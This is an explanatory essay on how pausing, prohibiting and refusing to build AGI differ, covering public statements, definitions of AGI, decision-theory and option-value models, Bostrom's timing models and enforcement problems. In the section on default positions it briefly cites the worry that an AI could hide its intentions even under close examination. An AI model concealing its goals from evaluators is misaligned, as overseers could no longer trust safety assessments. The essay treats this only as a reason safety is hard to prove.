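# Refusing to build AGI and pausing AI research: how they differ, and what could make a refusal last

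## What counts as pausing, banning or refusing to build AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Several companies are trying to build it. Since 2023 scientists, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of those companies have argued that somebody should hold back, but they mean quite different things by it. A laboratory that pauses halts a stated activity and expects to resume it, either on a set date or once some condition holds. Refusing means deciding not to build AGI, with no end date, and treating not building it as normal. A moratorium is a pause that several actors agree on or that a government imposes on them. A conditional prohibition falls between a pause and a refusal, because it is a ban that stays in force until somebody shows that stated conditions hold.

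The companies in question are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models of their time (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples). Their models begin with pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Later stages shape the result into a chatbot or an agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself). Engineers choose the data and the size of the pretraining run, but they don't choose the individual abilities the model gains from it, which causes much of the trouble with promises about AGI.

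The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The protest group Stop AI uses a figure of about 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It could follow soon after AGI if AI systems come to do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement.

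### Five features of any restraint

The answers to five questions describe a restraint, whoever proposes it.

1. What stops? It could be a training run, the release of a finished model, a capability (designing new viruses, say) or a whole field of research. A lab that stops only its releases can go on training in private.
2. Whom does it bind? One person, one lab, an industry, or all states.
3. What ends it? A date, a condition, or nothing.
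4. What happens if nobody acts? Either work resumes unless someone extends the halt, or the halt continues unless someone lifts it.
5. Who must prove what, and to whom? Builders may have to show that a system is safe, or critics may have to show that it is dangerous. The judge may be the lab's own board, an outside auditor, a regulator or the public.

The condition for ending a halt is separate from what happens by default. Suppose a lab halts a project "until safety work catches up". On paper, the halt could last forever. But if the lab's own managers decide when safety work has caught up, and their investors are waiting, the work will probably resume unless someone objects. So a reopening condition has two parts: what must happen before the restraint lifts, and who judges whether it has happened.

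### Four public positions

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Its signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so to sign (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, 2023). So was Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*, 2023). The number of signatures later reached 31,810.

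The request was narrower than its reputation suggests. Within days, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explained that it did not mean a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard is demanding, but the length of the pause was set in months and did not depend on meeting it. If every lab had stopped in March and written no protocols by September, nothing in the request would clearly have kept them from starting again. The phrase "at least" allowed for a longer pause, but the request named no one who could extend it.

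The Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, sets conditions instead of a time limit. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

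The list of signatories is an odd mix. The Future of Life Institute counts eight Nobel laureates on it, along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) led with two other signatories, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) noted that two people then working at OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The heads of AI companies mostly did not. People Matters lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk as non-signers, so Musk had backed the pause but did not back the prohibition. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

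Russell has denied that the Statement is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he describes it as a proposal to require adequate safety. Similarly, a new drug stays off the market until its maker shows that it works and is safe enough, and few people would call that a ban on drugs. But drug makers have a regulator to apply to and trials to run. The Statement provides no equivalent, and does not specify who would measure the scientific consensus or how much public support is enough. Two days before the Statement came out, the institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults, of whom 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either suspended until proven safe or banned outright. That figure combines people who would accept superintelligence on conditions with people who may never accept it, so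 it can't establish what "buy-in" would require.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify when to use those tools to slow development.

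Two months later, their most prominent signatory, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", adding that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed starting with outside evaluators who would have employee-like access to every frontier company, followed by an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the rate of progress, and then coordination between governments. He argued that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them with the extra time.

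Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorses the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters.

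In November both leading companies said more about the limits of pacing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, "Stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable." OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it advances. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

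The strictest campaigners want AGI never to exist. Stop AI wants governments to ban it permanently because, it argues, no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Guido Reichstadter, who helped found the group, spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025. In its written demands, the group also wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level and create an agency whose members must already believe that nobody can solve the problem of controlling AGI. Such an agency would never find that a condition for lifting the ban had been met, which seems to be the intention.

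Not every protester agrees. Morgan traces Stop AI's beginnings to a meeting through Pause AI, a separate group. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that at a march Pause AI's British branch organised in November 2026, one man asked for an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until people can do it safely. That is a conditional pause, which Stop AI would not accept.

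| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "Pace, do not stop", 2026 | "Never build it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Future of Life Institute; Musk, Wozniak, Bengio and others | Future of Life Institute; Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Bannon, Rice and others | Amodei and Altman; Musk and Hassabis in general terms | Stop AI |
| Operative words | "pause for at least 6 months" | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | "pacing does not mean halting model training" | "we should never build it" |
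| What stops | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Growth in capability that outruns safety work | All general-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above, existing ones included |
| Whom it binds | All AI labs, through governments if need be | Not stated; a prohibition implies states | Frontier companies, later states | Companies, through governments, starting in the US |
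| What ends it | Six months, or somewhat longer | Scientific consensus and public support together | No date; limits loosen as confidence in safeguards grows | Nothing |
| If nobody acts | Training resumes | The ban stays | Building continues | The ban stays |
| Who must prove what, to whom | Labs and experts: that systems under new protocols are safe. No judge named | Would-be builders: safety to scientists, and the case for building to the public. No judge named | Companies: that their safeguards suffice, to outside evaluators | Nobody could; the group holds that proof is impossible |

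The row on what happens if nobody acts groups the positions differently from the usual camps. The pause letter and the Statement came from one organisation and share some famous names, but building is the default under the letter, as it is for the lab leaders. Under the Statement the default is not to build, which is also Stop AI's position.

The lab leaders have also made written statements that sound like refusals. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. But in both cases the company keeps building until it is itself convinced of the danger, so the burden of proof falls on those who argue against building. OpenAI's thresholds would shift that burden to developers if the industry ever agreed on them, but as of the end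 of November 2026 they were a proposal.

### Why the definition of AGI matters

What a lab rules out by promising never to build AGI depends on the definition, and definitions differ. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Stop AI defines it as a system more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. One of the London marchers took it to mean "roughly human level". A model that outperforms most professionals at most desk work but still fails at some things a ten-year-old can do would be AGI by the marcher's definition and arguably by OpenAI's. It would not be AGI by Stop AI's definition, although Stop AI would have wanted it destroyed long before it became that capable.

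People also use the term "AGI" inconsistently, and a refusal meant to last decades would have to survive further changes in its use. SiliconANGLE's headline described the 2025 Statement as a call for the "suspension of AGI development", although the Statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. A lab could therefore build AGI and still comply with the Statement, as long as it didn't go on to build superintelligence. Stop AI's proposal is about AGI, but the message pinned to the group's social media page in January 2026 was a demand for a ban on "artificial super intelligence" (Stop AI, 2026). OpenAI, which helped popularise the term "AGI", gave it much less weight in its April 2026 principles than in its 2018 charter (Euronews, 2026).

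Vagueness matters more because a company would probably build AGI by gradually improving general models, not through a distinct project that it had to approve and pay for. Since each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, a lab that has refused to build AGI can honestly judge that little has changed and continue, and it may eventually build AGI without anyone having decided to.

One remedy is to set the limit using a quantity that the lab knows. Training compute is the obvious candidate, since engineers can calculate it before a run starts. Stop AI would begin with a cap of 10²⁵ operations, but the group concedes that any such cap goes out of date as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. It therefore proposes lowering the cap immediately to 10¹², ten trillion times less. The group defends that number by comparing it with the speed of an old IBM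 computer, but the cap is a total number of operations and speed is a rate. A modern laptop can perform 10¹² operations in a few seconds. Such a cap would prohibit nearly every neural network in commercial use, including the specialised tools that the group says it wants to allow.

OpenAI prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word. A lower perplexity is better, and a lab can track it during training. But it gives little information about what a model can do after engineers add tools and further training, which is presumably why OpenAI would also use other evaluations.

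### A lab that sells only coding agents

An imaginary company sells only coding agents. They take a request in plain language, then write, run and fix software until it works. The founders have sincerely promised in writing that they will never build AGI.

A company that sells coding agents might start with one that fixes bugs. Customers like it and ask for more, so the second version reads a hospital's billing rules before it writes the billing system. The third interviews the hospital's staff about what they need. The fourth plans a six-month project and assigns parts of it to copies of itself. To get that far, the company has had to pretrain on contracts, medical texts and ordinary conversation as well as code, because software can be about anything. By the fourth version the company may have built AGI, even though nobody there proposed it and each version was just a better coding product.

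They might not notice, either, because a company that sells coding agents tests them on coding and has no commercial reason to find out how well they would do at law or biology. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Those were general models, so this doesn't prove that a model that becomes good at coding also becomes good at other subjects. But if the company's agent is a general model sold for coding, its founders should expect similar gains in other subjects.

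Whether they have kept their promise depends on its wording. If they promised to sell only coding tools, they have kept it. If they promised not to build systems "generally smarter than humans", nobody has run the tests that would tell us. By Stop AI's standard, they broke it with the first version, if that version matched GPT-4.

The result is less obvious under the 2025 Statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi interprets it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. Selling a billing system would hardly count. But AI research is largely programming, and sooner or later the company will have its agents work on their own successors. That decision might well count, even though it wouldn't change what the company sells.

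The founders could have made their promise harder to break by accident if they had named acts that someone in the company has to approve. For example, they could have ruled out any pretraining run above a stated size, or the release of any model that scores above a stated level on tests outside coding. They could also have forbidden agents to do research on the next model unless a person approves each step. The speed limits on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November 2026 as a principle for legislation have a similar aim. The size limit would need regular revision, and outsiders would have to choose and run the tests. The research rule would probably put the company at the greatest disadvantage, because it would give up using its own agents for the work in which its rivals gain most from theirs.

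## Is a refusal made out of prudence any different from a long pause?

Suppose a lab refuses to build AGI because its founders think AGI would be too dangerous. Fifteen years later, researchers bring them a method for making it safe, and after months of study the founders can't find anything wrong with it. If they now agree to build, their refusal seems to have been a pause all along, with an end date that nobody knew. If they still refuse, danger can't be their reason, so they are no longer refusing out of prudence.

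A refusal made out of prudence depends on evidence of risk, so anyone who refuses for that reason should be willing to go ahead once the risk has gone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known opponents of superintelligence, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and want a treaty against superintelligence with no end date. But in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, they answer "No" and hope that humanity will one day manage the transition safely. By the definitions used here, they want a very long pause.

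Someone who thinks refusal still differs from a long pause could point to what happens by default, to reasons for refusing that no evidence can remove, or to the value of keeping a resolution without reconsidering it.

### The same evidence with a different default

Suppose two labs stop working on AGI on the same day, for the same reason. One pauses for five years, and the other refuses to continue until somebody shows that AGI would be safe. Five years later, some tests look good, others look alarming, and experts disagree. The lab that paused resumes, because its five years are up and nobody has given it a decisive reason not to, while the lab that refused stays stopped because nobody has shown that AGI would be safe. If the evidence had been overwhelming in either direction, both labs would probably have made the same choice.

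So the default matters when the evidence is unclear, and evidence about AGI may stay unclear for a long time. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who argued against an indefinite pause in 2023, saw no way to strictly prove that a new system is safe, since the main worry is an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that companies could meet that standard of proof within decades, perhaps even centuries. He meant this as a warning about pauses, but if he is right, a refusal that is open to evidence in principle could last about as long as one that isn't.

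The difficulty of proving safety doesn't settle which default to choose, though. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* asks how anyone would know that it was safe to end a pause. A commenter replied that people who keep training larger models don't know that it is safe to continue either, and that the only extra evidence they get is that they are still alive. The claim about evidence is overstated, because researchers can learn a lot from testing a stronger model. But the commenter is right that not knowing whether it is safe isn't an argument for building.

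The difference between refusing and pausing is therefore real, but it is a matter of degree. A five-year pause that renews automatically unless outsiders certify that AGI is safe is effectively a refusal.

### Reasons that can expire

Research could remove some reasons for refusing to build AGI, such as that nobody knows how to make it safe, or how to tell a safe system from one that is pretending. Other reasons would remain whatever researchers discovered. Someone may think that people should govern themselves, and that it would be wrong to let a machine run the world even if it ran it well. Showing that the machine is safe doesn't resolve that objection, just as showing that a king is wise and kind doesn't settle whether there should be a king.

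One can sort reasons for refusing to build AGI by asking whether a perfect proof of safety would lead the objector to agree to build it. If it would, the reason can expire.

The argument OpenAI made in November 2026 for limiting superintelligence is closer to prudence than it first looks. Altman and Brockman write that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", and they apply this even to a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match what people want. On their view, good behaviour wouldn't be enough. But the limits they propose would loosen over time, partly "as human capabilities grow", because they restrict the gap between people and machines, and more capable people could safely have more capable machines. The claim about control is also a claim about risk, which evidence could confirm or refute. The argument doesn't support refusing to build AGI,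 since OpenAI gives human control of the future as a reason to keep building AI as well as a reason to limit it.

A reason that cannot expire has to be about who should be in charge, regardless of whether people could stay in charge. Some people hold such views. A participant in the discussion under *Wei Dai's Shortform* wants a ban on AGI for at least a very long time and finds it "plausible that there is no time t" at which making certain AIs more capable than humans would be fine. Stop AI's position is harder to classify. The group objects on safety grounds, so evidence should count. But if it is right that proof is impossible, its reason will last unless someone finds another way to provide assurance, in which case it could expire suddenly.

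A refusal differs from a pause, however long, if the reasons for it don't expire. But a lab that acts on such reasons is refusing on principle, so they don't show that a refusal made out of prudence is any different from a long pause. They also give less protection than one might expect, because even though evidence can't remove a principle, the next chief executive may not share it. A lab that wants its refusal to survive a breakthrough in safety research should probably write its principle down early, while danger is also a reason to refuse. Otherwise its managers in 2050 will assume that danger was the only reason and that the breakthrough has dealt with it.

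### Keeping a resolution without reopening it

A lab could also accept that its reasons might expire and still decline to keep checking. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is rational, often using a story from Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would get the money before the time came to drink, and you could keep it without drinking. Tomorrow afternoon, then, you will have no reason to drink. You know that now, so it is hard to see how you could intend to.

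A lab that refuses to build AGI out of prudence may be in a similar position. Refusing could benefit it straight away if cautious researchers want to join it and regulators trust it more, but those benefits depend on people believing that it will never build AGI. If the founders can foresee that they would build it once the evidence or the money was good enough, they can't honestly intend never to build it, only to wait.

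In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan because one has adopted it. He contrasted three kinds of agent. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment, and so keeps abandoning its plans. A sophisticated agent foresees this and adopts only plans it will still want to follow later, so it gives up the benefits of any plan that takes resolve. A resolute agent adopts the best overall plan and sticks to it, even when some other act looks better taken by itself. McClennen argued that the resolute agent does better over time, by its own standards, than the other two.

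Critics reply that when the afternoon comes, drinking the toxin still does nothing except make you ill. McClennen's argument is also harder to apply to a company, because it works best when the same agent gets the benefits of a promise and makes the sacrifices needed to keep it. A chief executive who takes over in 2045 would have gained nothing from the goodwill of 2026 but would have to make all the sacrifices.

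Richard Holton's defence of resolutions in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) is less demanding, because it doesn't require anyone to act against their current judgement. He treats a resolution as an intention that people form to withstand desires they expect to have later. He argues that it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution, especially when the pressure to reconsider is what the resolution was meant to withstand, or when the person is likely to judge worse now than before. Someone who has given up drinking may do well not to reopen the question at a party, however good the arguments for one glass seem at the time.

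A lab can list in advance most of the situations that will tempt it to build AGI, such as a rival releasing a stronger model, a funding round about to fail, or its best researchers threatening to leave. Each will probably come with an argument that AGI has become safer, because the founders said they cared about safety. So the founders could write a rule against reopening the question on such occasions, and specify separately what kind of evidence would justify reopening it.

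Holton's resolutions still give way when circumstances have changed enough, so his account doesn't make a prudent refusal permanent. It does explain why a prudent lab might schedule no review, whereas a pause comes with a scheduled review at which everyone expects to argue for resuming.

### What giving up the option costs

Economists object to saying "never" when one could say "not yet", because keeping a choice open until more is known has value, which they call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the point about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but one that floods it can't get the valley back. A government that expects to learn more about what the valley is worth should therefore build the dam only if its expected benefits exceed its expected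 costs by some margin, even if the government is not averse to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give an example in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773. So the firm should wait, even though building now would make money on average.

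According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the economists Naudé and Gries applied the same idea to AI by modelling AGI as an irreversible investment under uncertainty, with a single decision-maker choosing when to invest. Option value is a reason not to build AGI yet, but it is equally a reason not to rule it out permanently, because a binding refusal also gives up an option. If learning is free and the people who decide later are competent, keeping the option can't make anyone worse off.

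An example shows how much depends on their competence. The numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that no one else builds AGI in the meantime. Success is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the lab builds now, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and the value is:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

Never building is worth 0. The lab could instead wait 20 years. There is a 60% chance that research during that time cuts the risk to 5%, which would make building worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. In the other 40% of cases the risk stays at 20%, the lab declines to build, and it gets 0. Since later benefits and harms count for less, the example multiplies them all by 0.7. The value of waiting is:

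0.6 × 0.7 × 45 = 18.9

Waiting therefore beats both building now and never building. But this assumes that whoever reviews the evidence after 20 years gets it right. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves the unsafe system with probability q. This reduces the value of waiting by 0.4 × 0.7 × 120 × q, or 33.6q, to 18.9 − 33.6q. Permanent refusal is better only if q is above about 56%, which means the reviewer would approve an unsafe system more often than a coin toss would.

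That seems to settle the matter against "never". But the 56% isn't robust.

| Change to the example | Value of waiting with a perfect reviewer | Error rate above which "never" wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 56% |
| Later payoffs multiplied by 0.3, not 0.7 | 8.1 | 56% |
| 30% chance that research cuts the risk, not 60% | 9.5 | 16% |
| 10% chance that research cuts the risk | 3.2 | 4% |
| Research cuts the risk to 8%, not 5% | 5.0 | 15% |
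| Catastrophe is worth −1,500, not −1,000 | 8.4 | 14% |
| Catastrophe is worth −2,000 | 0 | 0% |

The discount doesn't change the threshold, because it shrinks gains and losses by the same proportion. The result depends on how likely safety research is to succeed, how much risk remains if it does, and how bad a catastrophe would be. At the original payoffs, building is worthwhile only if the risk is below one in eleven, or about 9%. Even if research brought the risk down to 10%, which would be a huge achievement, the lab would still have no reason to build.

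In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. In the example, the 60% represents safety progress and q represents a failure of risk evaluation. Restraint lasting 20 years is worth something only if safety progress and risk evaluation both go reasonably well.

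In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk would pass 80% of the time. Suppose the lab in the example can review its system only with tests like this, the risk stays fixed during testing, and the lab builds only if the system passes every test. If the lab requires a single pass, q is 80% and it would have done better to refuse forever. Requiring more passes catches more unsafe systems but also rejects some of the safer ones. Waiting is worth more than never building only if the lab requires at least four passes in a row. It is worth most when the lab requires twelve, but even then its value is 7.9 rather than 18.9.

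Repeated reviews are dangerous too. Suppose research fails, and from the twentieth year on the lab reviews the unsafe system once a year, with only a 6% chance of wrongly approving it each time. Over twenty reviews, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 71%. With later disasters discounted at the same rate as before, the expected loss is about 21, which is more than waiting was worth. The risk builds up because there are so many reviews, even though the reviewers never get worse at their job. If the same people kept making the same judgement, the errors wouldn't be independent and the total risk would be lower. Still, the calculation gives a fairly concrete reason to follow Holton's advice and reopen the question rarely.

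### Bostrom's case against waiting long

Bostrom thinks that never building superintelligence would be a mistake even if the risk were very high. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying each year at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x that everyone dies immediately, launching increases average remaining life when:

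(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These results are very different from the worked example, in which a 20% risk was far too high, and nearly all of the difference comes from the payoffs. In Bostrom's model, the average person loses 40 years of life in a catastrophe and gains 1,360 from success. If success is worth 100, a catastrophe is therefore worth about −3, compared with −1,000 in the worked example. Whether a prudent person should refuse depends largely on which of those numbers is closer to the truth, and more safety research won't settle that.

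Bostrom doesn't propose launching at 97%, and his next model allows for waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives zero or less, it is best to launch at once. Otherwise it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is about 19% when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The waiting times below are from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* Bostrom posted online. The first entry in each cell is the wait if all future years of life count equally, and the second is the wait if they are discounted by 3% a year.

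| Share of the risk removed each year | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now / launch now | Launch now / never | Launch now / never |
| 1% | Launch now / launch now | Launch now / 29.1 years | 14.3 years / 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

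The longest waits come when research is slow but still makes progress, because fast research is soon finished and there is no point in waiting for research that achieves nothing. But "never" appears in the table once people care a little less about the distant future. With a 3% discount rate, the 97% limit in the simplest model drops to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far off to count for much.

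Binder (2021) reached a milder conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which weighs the risk from launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that selfish actors would accept a higher one.

If there is to be a pause, Bostrom wants it late. He expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks and months after a lab first has a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. After a year or so, he expects progress to slow again. Many of his scenarios therefore favour moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) formalises a similar trade-off. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and knowledge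 from weaker ones may go out of date as capabilities grow, but waiting for stronger models leaves earlier dangers unaddressed. In one of its cases, a pause at a milestone called the Automated Coder cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15%, and starting later does no better.

This creates a problem for a lab that refuses early. It says it will change its mind if the evidence changes, but much of the evidence may come from systems it has refused to build. In the worked example, the chance that waiting helps would then be much lower than 60%. In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the same objection to a pause. She argued that researchers need to test their ideas on real systems, and that their theoretical work before large language models existed had achieved very little. She worried that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. A pause that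 began at the end of 2026 would leave them with far stronger models, so her objection is weaker now, but it still applies.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly attacked its choice of whose interests to count. Bostrom considers only people alive today and measures how they fare in years of healthy life. According to another commenter's summary, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people also want things this measure leaves out, such as their children's survival. A different reader said the model treats human extinction as acceptable if everyone now alive benefits from the gamble on average. Others pointed out that it includes no outcome worse than death, such as a few powerful people using AI to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the view all things considered, and that he was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics would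 imply. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher, describing the paper in *Full speed ahead* as arguing for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 models mostly give delays of a few years. The two papers address different questions, so a lab that wanted to cite him for or against refusal would first have to decide how much future generations count.

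The case for hurrying can also stop applying. If doctors found a treatment that cut the death rate from ageing by 90%, it could make sense to wait much longer. Bostrom calculates that existing people would then lose less from a 50-year delay than they would now lose from a ten-year one. He told his critics that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer timelines optimal.

### How a pause becomes permanent

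Even people who favour a short halt may oppose one that they don't expect to end. Bostrom worries about a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" without anyone having chosen a permanent ban. He compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water. Officials could postpone a launch each time the date came round, like a swimmer on the edge who keeps thinking "not yet". The delay could continue even if every official were perfectly consistent. The people in charge tend to be neither very old nor very ill, so they personally gain from waiting a few decades. After that, a new group of healthy people holds the same posts and has the same reason to wait.

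So resolve may be necessary to end a pause as well as to keep one going. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, since a leading lab that pauses alone can do so only until a rival catches up. He worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing.

In 2023 Barnett put the chance that society would impose an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could legislate such a pause directly, extend a temporary one, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011, or make safety rules so strict that nobody could comply. Barnett also described how a pause could become harder to end the longer it lasts. Computer chips and algorithms keep improving while training is on hold, so ending the pause would cause a sudden jump in capability.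 That jump would grow with the length of the pause, giving governments a stronger reason to keep the pause in place.

Barnett's more serious objection is about enforcement. He reported that the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition had halved about every nine months. Belrose calculated that ten years of improvement in chips alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster. If algorithms also kept improving at the rate Barnett quoted, the combined gain over ten years would be more than 100,000-fold. That figure extrapolates from an uncertain estimate, and a ban that covered research would slow the improvement. Still, a government that begins by watching a few enormous data centres may end up having to watch ordinary computers. Barnett concluded that keeping up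 a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Belrose thought a worldwide pause unlikely, and believed that the institutions needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

Some people would count that as an existential risk, meaning a risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A commenter on *Bostrom Goes Unheard* argued that a permanent regime using AI tools to prevent superintelligence would qualify even if nobody died. By that definition, a pandemic that killed 99% of people might not qualify, because the survivors could recover.

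Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They agree that a ban can't hold forever, since researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or some rogue group would get around the rules. They also think that trying to keep humanity where it is forever would be a poor choice and would probably require draconian control over what people think and do. They want several decades in which biotechnology could make some people intelligent enough to build superintelligence correctly at the first attempt. They argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons provide some precedent for checking compliance during that time.

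This answers the charge of wanting tyranny better than it answers the worry about getting stuck. States control nuclear material without living under a world government, and large data centres are probably no harder to find than enrichment plants. But the plan depends on a second technology arriving before the controls fail. Somebody would also have to decide when the enhanced researchers are clever enough, and ordinary people would find that hard to judge. If they can't judge it, the end of the ban would depend on a reviewer whose q is unknown.

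Other supporters of a very long halt rely on arithmetic like that of *Astronomical Waste*. If the future could be enormous, waiting even a thousand years to improve the odds by one percentage point looks worthwhile. But if other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, carried a 1% chance of ending civilisation each decade, there would be an 18% chance of civilisation ending during a 200-year halt. At 3% a decade, the chance would be 46%. One possible reply is that a world able to cooperate on AI for two centuries would probably have got nuclear weapons under control as well. That may be so, but the halt would have to start in a less cooperative world.

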